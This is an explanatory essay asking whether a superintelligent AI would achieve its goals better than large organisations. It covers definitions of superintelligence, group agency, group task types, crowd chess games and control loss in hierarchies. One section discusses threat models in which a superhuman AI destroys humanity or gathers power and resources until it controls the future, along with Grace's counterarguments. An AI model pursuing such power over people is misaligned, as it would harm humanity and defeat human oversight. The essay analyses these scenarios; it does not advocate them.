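# Would a superintelligent AI achieve its goals better than large organisations?

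## What is being compared, and why does the comparison matter?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, such as proving theorems, designing drugs and planning military campaigns. An organisation is a lasting group of people with divided roles and some common goals, such as a company, an army or a state. Organisations build airliners and run postal services, which no person does alone, even though most of their members have ordinary abilities. An AI system could therefore surpass every living person and still achieve less than a large company does. Writers often explain superintelligence by comparing it with a single person, usually a very clever one, but that comparison doesn't show whether it would achieve more than an organisation. The answer depends partly on how "superintelligence" is defined, and people who use the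 word set very different standards for it.

### Which humans does a superintelligence have to beat?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's early essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the ablest humans in almost every field, not only in original scientific work but also in wisdom and in dealing with people. It could run on anything, including a network of computers. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community, though he grants that they can do things no individual can. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) reports that the term typically means intelligence that surpasses the sum of human intelligence, which is a much higher bar. This range of definitions is unsurprising, since researchers also disagree about what human-level AI is, as *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li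 and Smart, 2024) points out.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. The EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* entry, which is based on the book, describes the first as a system that does what an ordinary human mind does, only much faster. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, gives the example that it might write an operating system in a minute, which no number of people could do together. The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* entry, also based on the book, defines the second form as a system that is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks on a different level. AISafety.info gives the example that ten thousand average physicists, trying together to invent general relativity for the first time, would probably have failed where Einstein succeeded. Nobody can run that experiment, so the example illustrates the idea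 but doesn't prove anything about large groups.

Finally, the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* entry defines a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many general fields vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Companies come closest to this form. They can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because such work can be divided into pieces that individual people can handle. But they don't meet the definition, because they are among the existing systems that a collective superintelligence would have to vastly outperform. A body would qualify if it designed smartphones as today's manufacturers do and also far outperformed every existing laboratory, law firm and general staff.

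Bostrom thought each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so they differ in what a system can do directly. Those differences matter a good deal when comparing AI with organisations. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of searching for a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Extra minds help with parallel tasks, which many workers can do at once, but communication between them takes time and effort. Extra speed helps with those tasks and also with serial ones, whose steps must follow one another. A fast enough mind therefore seems able to do whatever a comparable crowd can. One possible exception is that a crowd brings varied knowledge and approaches, though a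 single fast system might also try varied approaches in turn.

The same notes describe organisations as slow compared with their own members. If someone steals chewing gum from a Target shop, an employee can react at once, but Target as a company does no new thinking at that moment. It did its thinking months or years earlier, when it worked out the procedures and incentives that put the employee there.

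*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, goes further than Bostrom by including organisations in the definition of superintelligence. It uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for one that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. Its example of such a collective is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI must reliably outperform such groups and take less time, perhaps a tenth as long or less. For a group of twenty thousand experts, that would mean surpassing 200,000 person-years of work in about a year.

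The comparison limits the human organisation to ten years and the technology of 2010. The date is fixed because people become more capable as their tools improve, so a standard based on human performance would otherwise keep rising. At the extreme, humans could match an ASI on every task by first building one and then giving it the task, which they could not do within these limits. The imagined organisation is still stronger than any real firm, because Genewein and colleagues let it recruit from the whole human population and take whatever size works best, down to a single brilliant individual.

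By this definition, an ASI outperforms large organisations at cognitive tasks, because a system that didn't would not count as an ASI. The definition leaves open whether anyone can build such a system and what it would achieve. Genewein and colleagues think physical and computational limits would constrain an ASI, and they don't consider it certain that one could cure ageing or restore the climate to its pre-industrial state.

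Under the weaker definition, a superintelligence is far better than the best individuals at nearly all cognitive tasks. This definition is more useful for the comparison because it leaves open whether such a system would outperform large organisations, so evidence can decide the question. Under the stronger definition, a superintelligence outperforms them by definition. It is easy to slide between the two. Someone might argue that superintelligence is near, meaning a system smarter than any person, and then that superintelligence would outclass any organisation, meaning a system that does so by definition. Even if both claims are true, it does not follow that a system able to outclass any organisation is near.

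Real organisations have also gained new tools since 2010. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts concludes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that an advanced AI should be compared with a human who has state-of-the-art AI. For example, an AI system that made art on its own initiative would be much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022, who had AI image tools. Genewein and colleagues considered a definition that would account for this, under which a system counts as an ASI once adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its general intelligence. They kept the 2010 version, partly because the alternative sets a higher bar, potentially much higher.

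### Do organisations have goals?

We can only ask whether an AI would pursue its goals better than an organisation if organisations have goals. In *Group agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that companies, churches and states can be agents in their own right, over and above the people who compose them. According to List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an agent has beliefs, which are internal states that represent how things are, and goals, which are states that represent how it would like things to be. It can also act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with its beliefs.

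List bases his case that firms and states are agents on how social scientists explain them. Economists treat the firm as a rational actor that maximises profit. Political scientists often model the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War as strategic players in a game. If we cannot explain such bodies well without ascribing goals to them, we have a provisional reason to think the goals are real, much as physicists believe in electromagnetic fields because their explanations require them. Pedestrians who happen to be on the same street do not meet this standard. In List's view, neither do workers on strike, who cooperate without forming a new agent.

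In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers reaches a similar conclusion using a definition from AI. He draws on Russell and Norvig's leading AI textbook, which defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Kuipers counts a corporation as an intelligent agent because it can have goals, make plans and use its resources to carry them out. It keeps some of its knowledge in databases and reports and most of it in the heads and skills of its staff, and it draws inferences partly through its business processes.

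That definition is broad enough to include a thermostat. Kuipers's better evidence is that Apple fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which could not have happened if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent. A sceptic will reply that other senior managers got rid of Jobs, not Apple. Kuipers agrees that managers did it, but adds that a political process among managers is also how a corporation makes a decision, much as competition among neurons produces a choice in a brain. He limits the claim to large corporations, because in a tiny one nobody could tell the company's agency from its founder's.

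Philosophers have long made the sceptic's point, and Fourie considers Velasquez's version the strongest sustained one. Velasquez argued that a corporation's actions always originate in its members. The corporation carries out and shapes their intentions, but people can speak of its own intentions only in an "as if" sense. Members also keep their own aims, which may have little to do with the purpose stated in the company's annual report. List replies that disagreement and even lasting power struggles inside a group do not count against its agency, provided that outsiders still need to ascribe goals to the group to explain its overall behaviour.

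*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) treats a group as an agent when viewing its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. It then measures how far different voting mechanisms turn a set of voters into one collective agent, so agency comes in degrees. For the comparison with AI, how closely a ministry's conduct fits its official goal matters much more than whether it has intentions in the full sense. The fit is less close when officials are after promotion or a quiet life.

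Developers can run many copies of one AI model at once. Each running copy is an instance, and many instances working towards a common goal form an AI collective. Genewein and colleagues note that a single ASI might consist of millions of instances. The comparison may then be between a collective of people and a collective of AI instances, and the instances may not hold to a common goal more firmly than a company's staff do.

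### Efficiency, creativity and power

"Better" can also mean more efficient, more creative or more powerful. Efficiency is how much one achieves with given time and resources. Creativity is producing ideas or strategies that are both new and useful. Power is the ability to get one's way when others resist. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Baking more cakes an hour in the same oven is a gain in efficiency, and inventing a new kind of cake is a creative success, but neither gives the baker power over a landlord who wants the shop back.

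Large organisations do not do equally well on all three. Kuipers wrote in 2012 that corporations as such have no imagination, which he described as the ability to envision a state of affairs that does not yet exist. At Apple, he wrote, Jobs supplied it and insisted that the designs live up to it. He was far more impressed by corporate power, writing that companies such as Exxon and Halliburton negotiate with sovereign states as peers, weaker than a few of them and stronger than most. Much of that strength comes from owning property, signing contracts and spending money to influence voters, rather than from thinking. Corporations also have no fixed lifespan, so they can earn compound interest over many decades.

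An AI system might analyse a market far better than an oil company does but have no oil, contracts or allies in parliament. Three claims about such a system need separate evidence: that it thinks better than an organisation, that it achieves more, and that it can prevail against organisations that resist it. Proving a series of difficult theorems would support the first claim. It would support the second much less, because most goals require more than proofs, and on its own it would be almost no evidence for the third.

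### From smarter than a person to stronger than humanity

These distinctions bear on catastrophic risk because a familiar line of reasoning passes over them. Humans rule over other animals because humans are more intelligent; so a machine more intelligent than humans would come to rule over humans. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with the later book, states the premise: humanity owes its dominant position to the ingenuity of its brains, and not to strong muscles or sharp teeth. If "more intelligent than humans" means more intelligent than a person, the conclusion has skipped every organisation in between. (Some people reason in the other direction, from corporations that are already superhuman and have not destroyed anyone's world.)

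Grace is answering arguments that a superhuman AI will either destroy humanity quickly or gather power and resources until it controls the future. In both versions, the threshold is the intelligence of one human. Grace thinks this gets the source of human power wrong. Humans are powerful, she argues, largely because they share their modest discoveries and accumulate them over generations. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, a person of average ability in twenty-first-century America who can order drinks from across the oceans. Much of Bob's power did come from intelligence, but very little of that intelligence was his own. He can also coordinate with millions of others through banks and instant messaging, while Alice had at best an occasional meeting of tribes. Individual brilliance doesn't seem to give people much advantage within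 one society either, since geniuses today live roughly as other people do.

Grace's main example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. It took a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, an exceptionally able mathematician, worked on it. Grace accepts that the project might have needed twice as many person-years without certain people, but she suspects these were the people who ran it more than the scientists. In her view, anyone who expects an entity somewhat smarter than a person to produce still better weapons is confusing a human with a human society, and is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

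Bostrom can answer part of this. In his essay, he attributes to human brains the social organisation and accumulated technology that Grace considers the real causes, and in his 2014 book he cites the skills of isolated hunter-gatherer bands as a sign that brains matter apart from membership in a huge society. That may well explain why humans, and not chimpanzees, have complex societies. It does not show that a machine slightly more intelligent than a single human would run the world, because humans who are slightly more intelligent than their neighbours do not run it either.

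The Manhattan Project example is limited because von Neumann was one man working at human speed. An effort that could have made thousands of von Neumanns and put them in every department would have been a different project, and how many instances an AI system could run is an empirical question. Similarly, Grace does not expect society-sized accomplishments from an entity unless it is itself society-sized, but she does not rule out great progress by many AI systems whose combined abilities exceed those of a large human group.

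She also makes her objection much less reassuring by conceding that if human success comes from shared knowledge and coordination, an AI's success probably will too, and AI systems may excel at both. They can read most of what people have written down, though some knowledge is harder to get that way, such as the habits people copy from one another and the intellectual work embodied in a factory, which not even its owner could put into words. Still, her best guess, for which she offers no measurements, is that AI systems easily do better than humans both at drawing on humanity's stock of information and at coordinating. That would leave them in a stronger position than the picture of a lone genius suggests.

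The objection that remains after the concession is mostly about social position. A person's power in a modern society depends on whether others employ, pay, obey or elect them, and humans may choose not to treat AI systems in any of these ways. Any money an AI's work earns may go to the company that owns the AI. Grace argues that the AI would then be at a severe disadvantage in building up power step by step, however good its work is.

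## How much more can an organisation do than its ablest member?

The Manhattan Project could use a hundred thousand people because they could do much of the work in parallel. Other work is harder to divide. Extra members can multiply what a group achieves, improve it slightly or make it worse, depending mostly on how their contributions combine.

### Steiner's task types

In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks partly by how the group's result depends on its members' results. *Group Performance and Leadership* (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012) explains his scheme in terms of a group's potential, which is what the group would achieve if it combined its members' individual performances perfectly.

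In an additive task, such as pulling a heavy weight, the group's result is the sum of what its members do. Doubling the number of equally able members doubles the group's potential result, so a large organisation can outperform its ablest member by almost any amount.

In a disjunctive task, the group has to settle on one answer, as when a team must name the cause of an engine fault. The group's potential is the best answer any member can give. Adding members helps, because each might be the one who finds the solution, but each new member helps less than the last. Suppose each person has an independent 50 per cent chance of solving a problem. The chance that at least one member solves it is 75 per cent for a pair and 87.5 per cent for a trio. Twenty people would all fail less than once in a million attempts, so a twenty-first would add almost nothing.

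In a conjunctive task, every member must succeed, so the group can do no better than its weakest member. If each climber in a roped party has a 90 per cent chance of getting past an overhang, two climbers have an 81 per cent chance of both succeeding, and ten have about a 35 per cent chance of all succeeding. A large group is therefore less likely to succeed than one able person. It can reduce this disadvantage if the task divides into parts, for example by sending the best climbers ahead to fix ropes for the others.

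Lecture notes from the University of Oregon, *Task performance*, add a type of task in which the group averages its members' judgements. When several managers estimate next year's sales, their overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. The average should therefore be more accurate than most of the individual estimates, though not necessarily more accurate than the best one.

Groups often fall short of their potential, and psychologists call the gap process loss. In 1913 Ringelmann reported that people pulling together each pulled less, on average, as the group grew. Later experiments found that this was largely because the members didn't all pull hardest at the same moment. Some people also try less hard when nobody can tell what they contributed.

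Brainstorming has a similar problem. Researchers have compared groups that brainstormed aloud to the same number of people writing down ideas in separate rooms, whose lists were then merged. The talking groups almost always produced fewer ideas, mainly because only one person can speak at a time. Their ideas were also no better on average.

In disjunctive tasks, the group must also choose the right answer once a member has it. In 1954 Torrance gave a problem to US Air Force crews, each made up of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. Crews failed to adopt the correct solution in a tenth of cases when the pilot had found it before the discussion, and in a third of cases when the gunner, who had the lowest status on board, had found it.

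Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck also allow for process gains, through which a group can exceed its potential. For example, one member's remark might give another an idea she would not have had alone. So even on disjunctive tasks, a group can outperform its best member working alone, but only if it gains more from discussion than it loses.

### Parallel and serial tasks

An organisation's advantage over its ablest member also depends on whether its members can work at the same time. Adding up ten thousand numbers is a parallel task, because ten people can take a thousand each and then add their totals. Simulating the weather hour by hour is largely serial, because nobody can work out what happens at noon before knowing what happened at eleven.

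Most projects mix serial work with work that can be divided. Suppose a project would take one person 1,000 hours, of which 100 are serial and the other 900 can be divided perfectly. Ten people would need 190 hours, 100 for the serial work and 90 for the rest. A thousand people would need about 101 hours, and no team, however large, could finish in less than 100. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. It overstates how fast large teams can work, because it ignores the time they spend on coordination.

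Organisations therefore do much better on throughput, the amount of work they finish in a given time, than on latency, the time one piece of work takes from start to finish. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compares them to sending a computer disk by post. The disk takes days to arrive but holds so much that the average rate of transfer can be far higher than over a dial-up connection. A tax office with enough clerks can process a million returns a month, but hiring more clerks doesn't let anyone read a return faster. In practice the return also waits on several desks, and each layer of management that has to approve something adds delay.

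In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses two tasks to show how much an organisation's advantage over its ablest member can vary. Boeing could probably design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could alone. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play the board game Go in 2010, it would probably have played little better than its strongest player and lost to the world champion.

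Engineers can divide an airliner into wings, engines and electronics, agree on how the parts will fit together, give each part to a specialist, and test many of the parts separately. Miles points out that specialisation gives a group a wider range of skills than any one person has, but not a higher level of skill in each. The engine is still only as good as engine designers can make it. Go is harder to divide this way. A move that looks good in one corner may be bad for the whole board, so somebody has to judge the entire position.

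Arbital claims that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. It offers no measurements, and the claim seems too simple. Someone must weigh everything together when deciding whether to enter a new market, but hundreds of people can first study the customers, costs and competitors, and a brilliant employee working alone would not have their findings.

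### Choosing the best of many ideas

Even if a group can't divide a problem, each member can propose a solution and the group can keep the best one. Miles built a simple model of how much this helps. Each person's idea gets a quality score drawn at random from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (SD) of 20, so about two thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120.

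If the scores are independent, the expected score of the best idea among n people is

mean + SD × m(n),

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and SD 1. This maximum grows very slowly. The table gives the results, along with those for a case in which the proposers think partly alike, which the formula further below covers.

| People | m(n) | Best idea, independent scores | Best idea, correlation of 0.5 |
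|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 111 | 108 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 131 | 122 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 150 | 135 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 165 | 146 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 197 | 169 |

A hundred people raise the expected result by half, and increasing the group to a thousand adds only another 15 points. In the video, Miles gives lower figures, about 125 for a hundred people and 135 for a thousand. His figures fit a standard deviation closer to 10 than to the 20 he states, but the gains shrink in the same way with either value.

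These numbers measure the group's gain over an average member. Its gain over an exceptional member is much smaller. Suppose a hundred ordinary people are joined by a star whose ideas score 160 on average, with the same SD of 20. The best of all 101 ideas then has an expected score of roughly 165, about five points more than her idea alone. If she instead had two independent ideas and kept the better one, its expected score would be about 171. An organisation that depends on good ideas may therefore gain more by giving its best thinker another week to think than by consulting everybody else.

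The model flatters large groups by assuming that their members' ideas are independent. People who trained at the same schools and read the same reports tend to miss the same things. Let r be the correlation between any two people's scores on the same problem, where 0 means that the scores are unrelated and 1 means that they always match. Each score then has a part that everyone shares and a part that belongs to the individual. Choosing the best idea can only take advantage of the individual part, which has a smaller spread, so the expected best becomes

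mean + SD × √(1 − r) × m(n).

With r = 0.5, the gain from a group of any size is about 71 per cent of what it would be if its members' ideas were independent. Fewer than sixty people with independent ideas would do as well as a thousand such people. With r = 1, the whole group does no better than one person. Many instances of one AI model would be limited in the same way if they kept having the same ideas.

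The model also assumes that somebody recognises the best idea. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck note that some problems have a "eureka effect", meaning that the correct solution is obvious once someone has found it. For example, anyone can check a password by trying to open the file with it. It is much harder to tell from drawings whether a rocket design will fail, and building the rocket to find out is expensive. If the judges' ratings have a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality, the expected gain from choosing among independent ideas falls by half, so a hundred people would reach about 125 instead of 150.

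An organisation's leaders may therefore reject ideas better than any they could have produced. Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo once played a famous winning move that a commentator first took for a mistake, and a panel of experts might well have rejected it. Hiring more people to make suggestions does little to stop leaders from rejecting the best ones.

### Kasparov versus the World

Arbital cites a 1999 chess game as evidence that crowds don't play far above the level of their best members. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, played White against the World Team, which was open to anyone who wanted to vote on Black's moves over the internet. More than 58,000 people voted at some point, according to Microsoft (1999), which hosted the game. They had up to a day to vote on each move, and four players aged 14 to 19 advised them. The World Team resigned after 62 moves, four months after the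 game began.

The crowd lost its chess game against Kasparov, but it played far better than its typical member could have. Michael Nielsen reports in his essay *Kasparov versus the World* that 2.4 per cent of the votes on one move were for illegal moves. Yet Kasparov said he put more energy into this game than into any other in his career, and that he often couldn't tell who was winning.

Nielsen gives much of the credit to Krush, who was 15. While most of the other experts ignored the public forum, she collected its best suggestions in an analysis tree, a branching record of possible moves and replies that anyone could consult. The tree saved people from working through lines that others had already refuted, and it gave voters an argument for the recommended move. From move 10 to move 50, the World Team always played the move she recommended. An earlier internet crowd without such a system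 had lost badly to Anatoly Karpov, a former world champion.

Krush's first success, on move 10, was her own discovery. Krush and Regan (1999) recount in *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* that she found a new queen move while studying positions on an old pocket set. She showed it to her trainers, but she also had to persuade thousands of voters that it was good. She introduced it on the forum and wrote to Pähtz about it before the vote, which it won narrowly. Kasparov called it "a great move, an important contribution to chess".

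Nielsen concludes that the World Team became stronger than any of its individual players, and arguably stronger than any player in history except Kasparov at his peak. That overstates the evidence, because most of the crowd contributed very little. Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, estimate that about 5,000 people voted on a typical move and that 90 to 95 per cent of them saw only the official advisers' suggestions. They also estimate that a core of 10 to 20 people produced the regular, respected analysis on the forum.

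Some of the contributors were also extremely strong players. Krush worked closely with the grandmaster Alexander Khalifman, who won the world championship of FIDE, the international chess federation, while the game was in progress, though Kasparov held a rival title. A tournament player commenting on Nielsen's essay put Khalifman only about 150 rating points below Kasparov, and Krush 300 to 400 below. He added that slow play removes much of a champion's advantage, because everyone can consult books and move the pieces around while thinking. He thought three grandmasters analysing together at one move a day would be favourites against Kasparov.

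Nobody knows how well Khalifman would have done alone at that pace, so we can't conclude from the game that the crowd played better than its ablest member. Both sides also used chess programs, and Kasparov took advice from other strong players, so the game wasn't purely a contest between a crowd and one mind.

The ending shows how a disjunctive task can go wrong. According to Marko and Haworth, the World Team's position became theoretically lost at move 54. Bacrot had recommended a queen move that would have held the draw, but Krush and others on the forum preferred a pawn move, and the voters followed them. Four moves later, an email failure delayed Krush's recommendation, and the voters chose a move that the forum's analysts already knew would lose quickly. The voters had learned to trust the best coordinator, which served them well for forty moves, but it also meant they followed her when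 she was wrong.

Later games of this kind have had mixed results. Magnus Carlsen beat a crowd of Norwegians in 2014, and Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion, beat around 70,000 people in 2024 (Paul, *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*). In 2025, Carlsen drew with a team of more than 143,000 after six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025). That team, which had five coaches, nearly blundered on move five, when 35 per cent of voters chose a move that would have lost a piece and the better move won by only 700 votes (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*).

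The larger crowd did better than the previous year's smaller one, but the opponent and the coaches were also different. By 2025 free chess programs were much stronger than Carlsen, and any voter who consulted one would have raised the crowd's level. So these games give no reliable estimate of how much another 70,000 people improve a crowd's play. None of these crowds beat a reigning or former world champion.

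### Experiments with small groups

Chess crowds are unusual, but psychologists have measured groups on a wider range of tasks. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise as general intelligence. In *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) asked whether groups that do well on one kind of task also tend to do well on others.

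In *Evidence from a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley and colleagues assigned 699 people to 192 groups across two studies. In the first, 40 groups of three worked on a set of tasks for up to five hours. The second had 152 groups of two to five people. The tasks included solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, and planning a shopping trip with one shared car. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single statistical factor accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation between groups. The researchers called this factor collective intelligence, or c.

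The factor also predicted results on tasks outside the set. According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, a 2025 paper that reviews this research, the factor's correlation with performance was 0.52 for a computerised game of checkers and 0.28 for an architectural design task. It correlated only weakly (0.15) with the members' average intelligence. Groups scored higher when their members were better at reading emotions and took more equal turns in speaking. If that holds generally, an organisation could gain a good deal by improving how people within its teams talk to one another, without hiring cleverer people.

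Woolley and her collaborators have replicated the findings several times, but other researchers have found weaker effects. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) combined results from 857 groups and found an average correlation of 0.26 between c and performance on separate tasks. Only four of the studies took account of the members' individual intelligence. In the others, c may have predicted performance partly because the better groups had cleverer members.

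The explanation for c is also in doubt. *High-performing teams*, a 2024 study, reports no significant link between collective intelligence and turn-taking, skill at reading emotions or the share of women in the group. It also cites earlier analyses that put the correlation between members' average intelligence and group performance at 0.31, so individual ability seems to matter at least as much as Woolley and colleagues' results suggest. Many people score close to the maximum on the test of reading emotions, so it may not separate the good from the very good.

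Even if c is real, it measures how well groups do relative to other groups, not whether a group does better than its best member would have done alone. The experiments also used groups of at most five people for a few hours, whereas a company can spend years choosing its staff, dividing up the work and correcting its procedures. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about how a large organisation would compare with one exceptional mind, whether human or artificial.

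### Where organisations are hard to beat

Organisations have their greatest advantage in work that needs more hours or more kinds of expertise than one person has, and that can be split into many parts that people can check separately. Designing an airliner is work of this kind. Suppose a design takes 10,000 person-years. A machine that did the work of ten engineers would need a thousand years to finish it alone, even if it were much cleverer than any of them. To compete with the manufacturer, an AI system would need to think enormously faster than people, run as many instances at once, or find a design method that avoids most of the work.

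An organisation's advantage over its ablest member shrinks when the steps of a task must be done one after another, when someone has to judge a problem as a whole, or when good answers are hard to recognise. Examples include negotiating a deal face to face and commanding a ship in battle. Organisations usually give such tasks to one able person or a small team and have other staff do the preparation. An AI system that clearly surpassed the best individuals could beat a large organisation at these tasks without being large itself, if it had comparable information.

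Time pressure increases the AI's chances. The World Team had most of a day per move to collect suggestions, refute bad ones and persuade its voters. With one minute, it could have done little more than follow its strongest player, while a single fast system would still have had time to examine the position.

Most large undertakings combine both sorts of work. A military campaign depends on a few decisions about where and when to attack, which one outstanding commander may make better than a committee. It also depends on millions of hours of moving fuel, repairing vehicles and feeding soldiers. An AI system could be much better than a general staff at making these decisions and still need an organisation of people or machines to carry them out.

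## Would an AI avoid the inefficiencies of large organisations?

Projects as large as building an airliner or fighting a military campaign need many workers, and coordinating them takes a lot of time and effort. Some of this inefficiency arises because people forget things, leave, compete for promotion and cannot copy their knowledge into someone else's head. The rest comes from size and would affect any large group. An AI collective might avoid the human problems, but it would still have those caused by its size.

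### Orders lose something on the way down

A chief executive rarely gives an order directly to the person who carries it out. It passes through several managers, and each of them interprets it, leaves something out and adds a priority of his own. The economist Oliver Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, modelled what this does to a firm. Suppose each layer of the hierarchy carries out a share a of what the layer above intended. In a firm with L layers the order changes hands L − 1 times, so the share of the original intention that survives at the bottom is

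a^(L − 1).

The share that doesn't survive is the control loss.

In a firm with seven layers where every manager has seven subordinates, the bottom layer has 7^6, or 117,649, workers. If a is 0.9, about 53 per cent of the chief executive's intention reaches them. If each manager had 49 subordinates, the firm could reach as many workers with only four layers, and 73 per cent would survive. If a rose to 0.99, the seven-layer firm would keep 94 per cent. Cutting the loss at each step from 10 per cent to 1 per cent therefore preserves more of the intention than removing three layers.

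Control loss can also limit how large a firm grows. Suppose each worker costs the firm 100 a day, including a share of the managers' pay, and would bring in 150 if the work followed the plan completely. If a is 0.9, a worker brings in about 109 in a four-layer firm and 98 in a five-layer firm, so the firm should stop at four layers. It would then have 343 workers if each manager has seven subordinates, or 117,649 if each has 49. If a is 0.99, a worker brings in more than 100 in any firm of up to 41 layers. Even with seven subordinates per manager, a firm with thirteen layers would need more workers than there are people on Earth, so it would run out of people long before it reached 41.

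Seven layers is realistic for a large company. Canbäck reported in a 2002 doctoral thesis that no American business had more than ten. It is less realistic to assume that *a* stays the same however many subordinates a manager has. In a 40-hour week, a manager can give seven subordinates almost six hours each, but 49 subordinates only about 49 minutes each. If having less time for each subordinate reduced *a* from 0.9 to 0.81, the four-layer firm would do no better than the seven-layer one.

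Calvo and Wellisz (1978) showed that the limit on a firm's size also depends on how managers supervise. The number of layers may limit the firm's size if workers can tell when a supervisor is checking on them, but not if they can't.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, are more pessimistic. They simulated a version of Williamson's model in which the quality of communication between layers changes over time. They conjecture that every hierarchy eventually becomes permanently uncontrollable, even in a stable environment, and that organisations without a hierarchy do too. A simulation can only make this plausible, but if it is true, an AI collective could not avoid the problem by removing its managers.

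### Other costs of size

Agency costs arise because people who act for others also have aims of their own. In 1976 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided these costs into three parts: what the employer spends on watching the employee, what the employee spends on proving trustworthy, and what the employer still loses despite both. This loss can occur without laziness, theft or ill will. Arbital gives the example of an executive who passes up a gain for the company because she fears personal legal liability.

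Communication also becomes harder as a group grows. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people have 45 possible links, a hundred have 4,950, and the 117,649 workers above have about 6.9 billion. A hierarchy avoids most of these links because each person talks mainly to one manager and a few subordinates. The seven-layer firm needs only about 137,000, including those between managers, but it suffers control loss. Connecting everyone directly to one centre would take even fewer links, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) point out in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, but no human chief executive could keep up with 117,649 subordinates.

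Some knowledge never reaches the top of an organisation. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a central planner could not run an economy well, because so much depends on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples was knowing which vehicles are about to travel half empty. The vehicle will have left by the time somebody has reported this to a ministry. Much other knowledge is tacit, meaning people can use it but cannot put it into words.

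In Luis Garicano's 2000 model, hierarchy is partly an answer to this problem. Workers deal with common problems themselves and pass unusual ones up to managers who know more. This saves managers' time, but they hear only about problems that someone below them recognised as unusual.

### What could an AI collective do differently?

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence that grow as computers improve. AI systems can take in and produce information faster, think faster, hold more in working memory, move from one computer to another, make lossless copies of themselves, and directly share what they learn. Copying and direct sharing would change the workforce most.

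A new engineer may need months to learn a company's systems, and she takes that knowledge with her when she leaves. A company could copy an AI engineer and its memory, so each copy would start with everything the original had learned. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagines Google with a million copies of its best engineers. A company could also copy a whole team that works well together and give each copy a different project. Because the company would pay for training once and use the result thousands of times, it could afford far more training than any human employee gets. Patel is only "25% sure" that his essay roughly describes how such firms would work.

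Instances could also learn from one another's experience. Genewein and colleagues note that copies of one model could average the changes that learning makes to their internal settings. In the AI firm Patel imagines, a central AI modelled on Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sends out specialised copies and later absorbs what they have learned. The real Pichai has to rely on filtered reports and summaries. Patel expects the AI firm to have almost no miscommunication.

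That seems too optimistic. Genewein and colleagues warn that observing someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make good ones. A record of a doctor's prescriptions, for instance, may omit what she noticed about each patient. Narrow channels can also be useful, and Patel suggests in a footnote that AI firms may want to keep communication in something like words, because compressing information forces the sender to work out what matters.

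### Better managers or fewer layers

An AI collective could reduce control loss by making each handover more faithful or by having fewer handovers. Patel concentrates on the first, imagining that copies of the AI chief executive replace all of Google's 30,000 middle managers. The layers might all remain, but each handover would be more faithful because every manager would know what the chief executive thinks and share its priorities.

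Genewein and colleagues argue that human organisations need deep hierarchies partly because people communicate slowly, and that an AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee. The following table shows how much difference this would make to a workforce of 117,649.

| Subordinates per manager | Layers | Managers | Intention that survives, a = 0.9 | Intention that survives, a = 0.99 |
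|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 19,608 | 53% | 94% |
| 49 | 4 | 2,451 | 73% | 97% |
| 343 | 3 | 344 | 81% | 98% |
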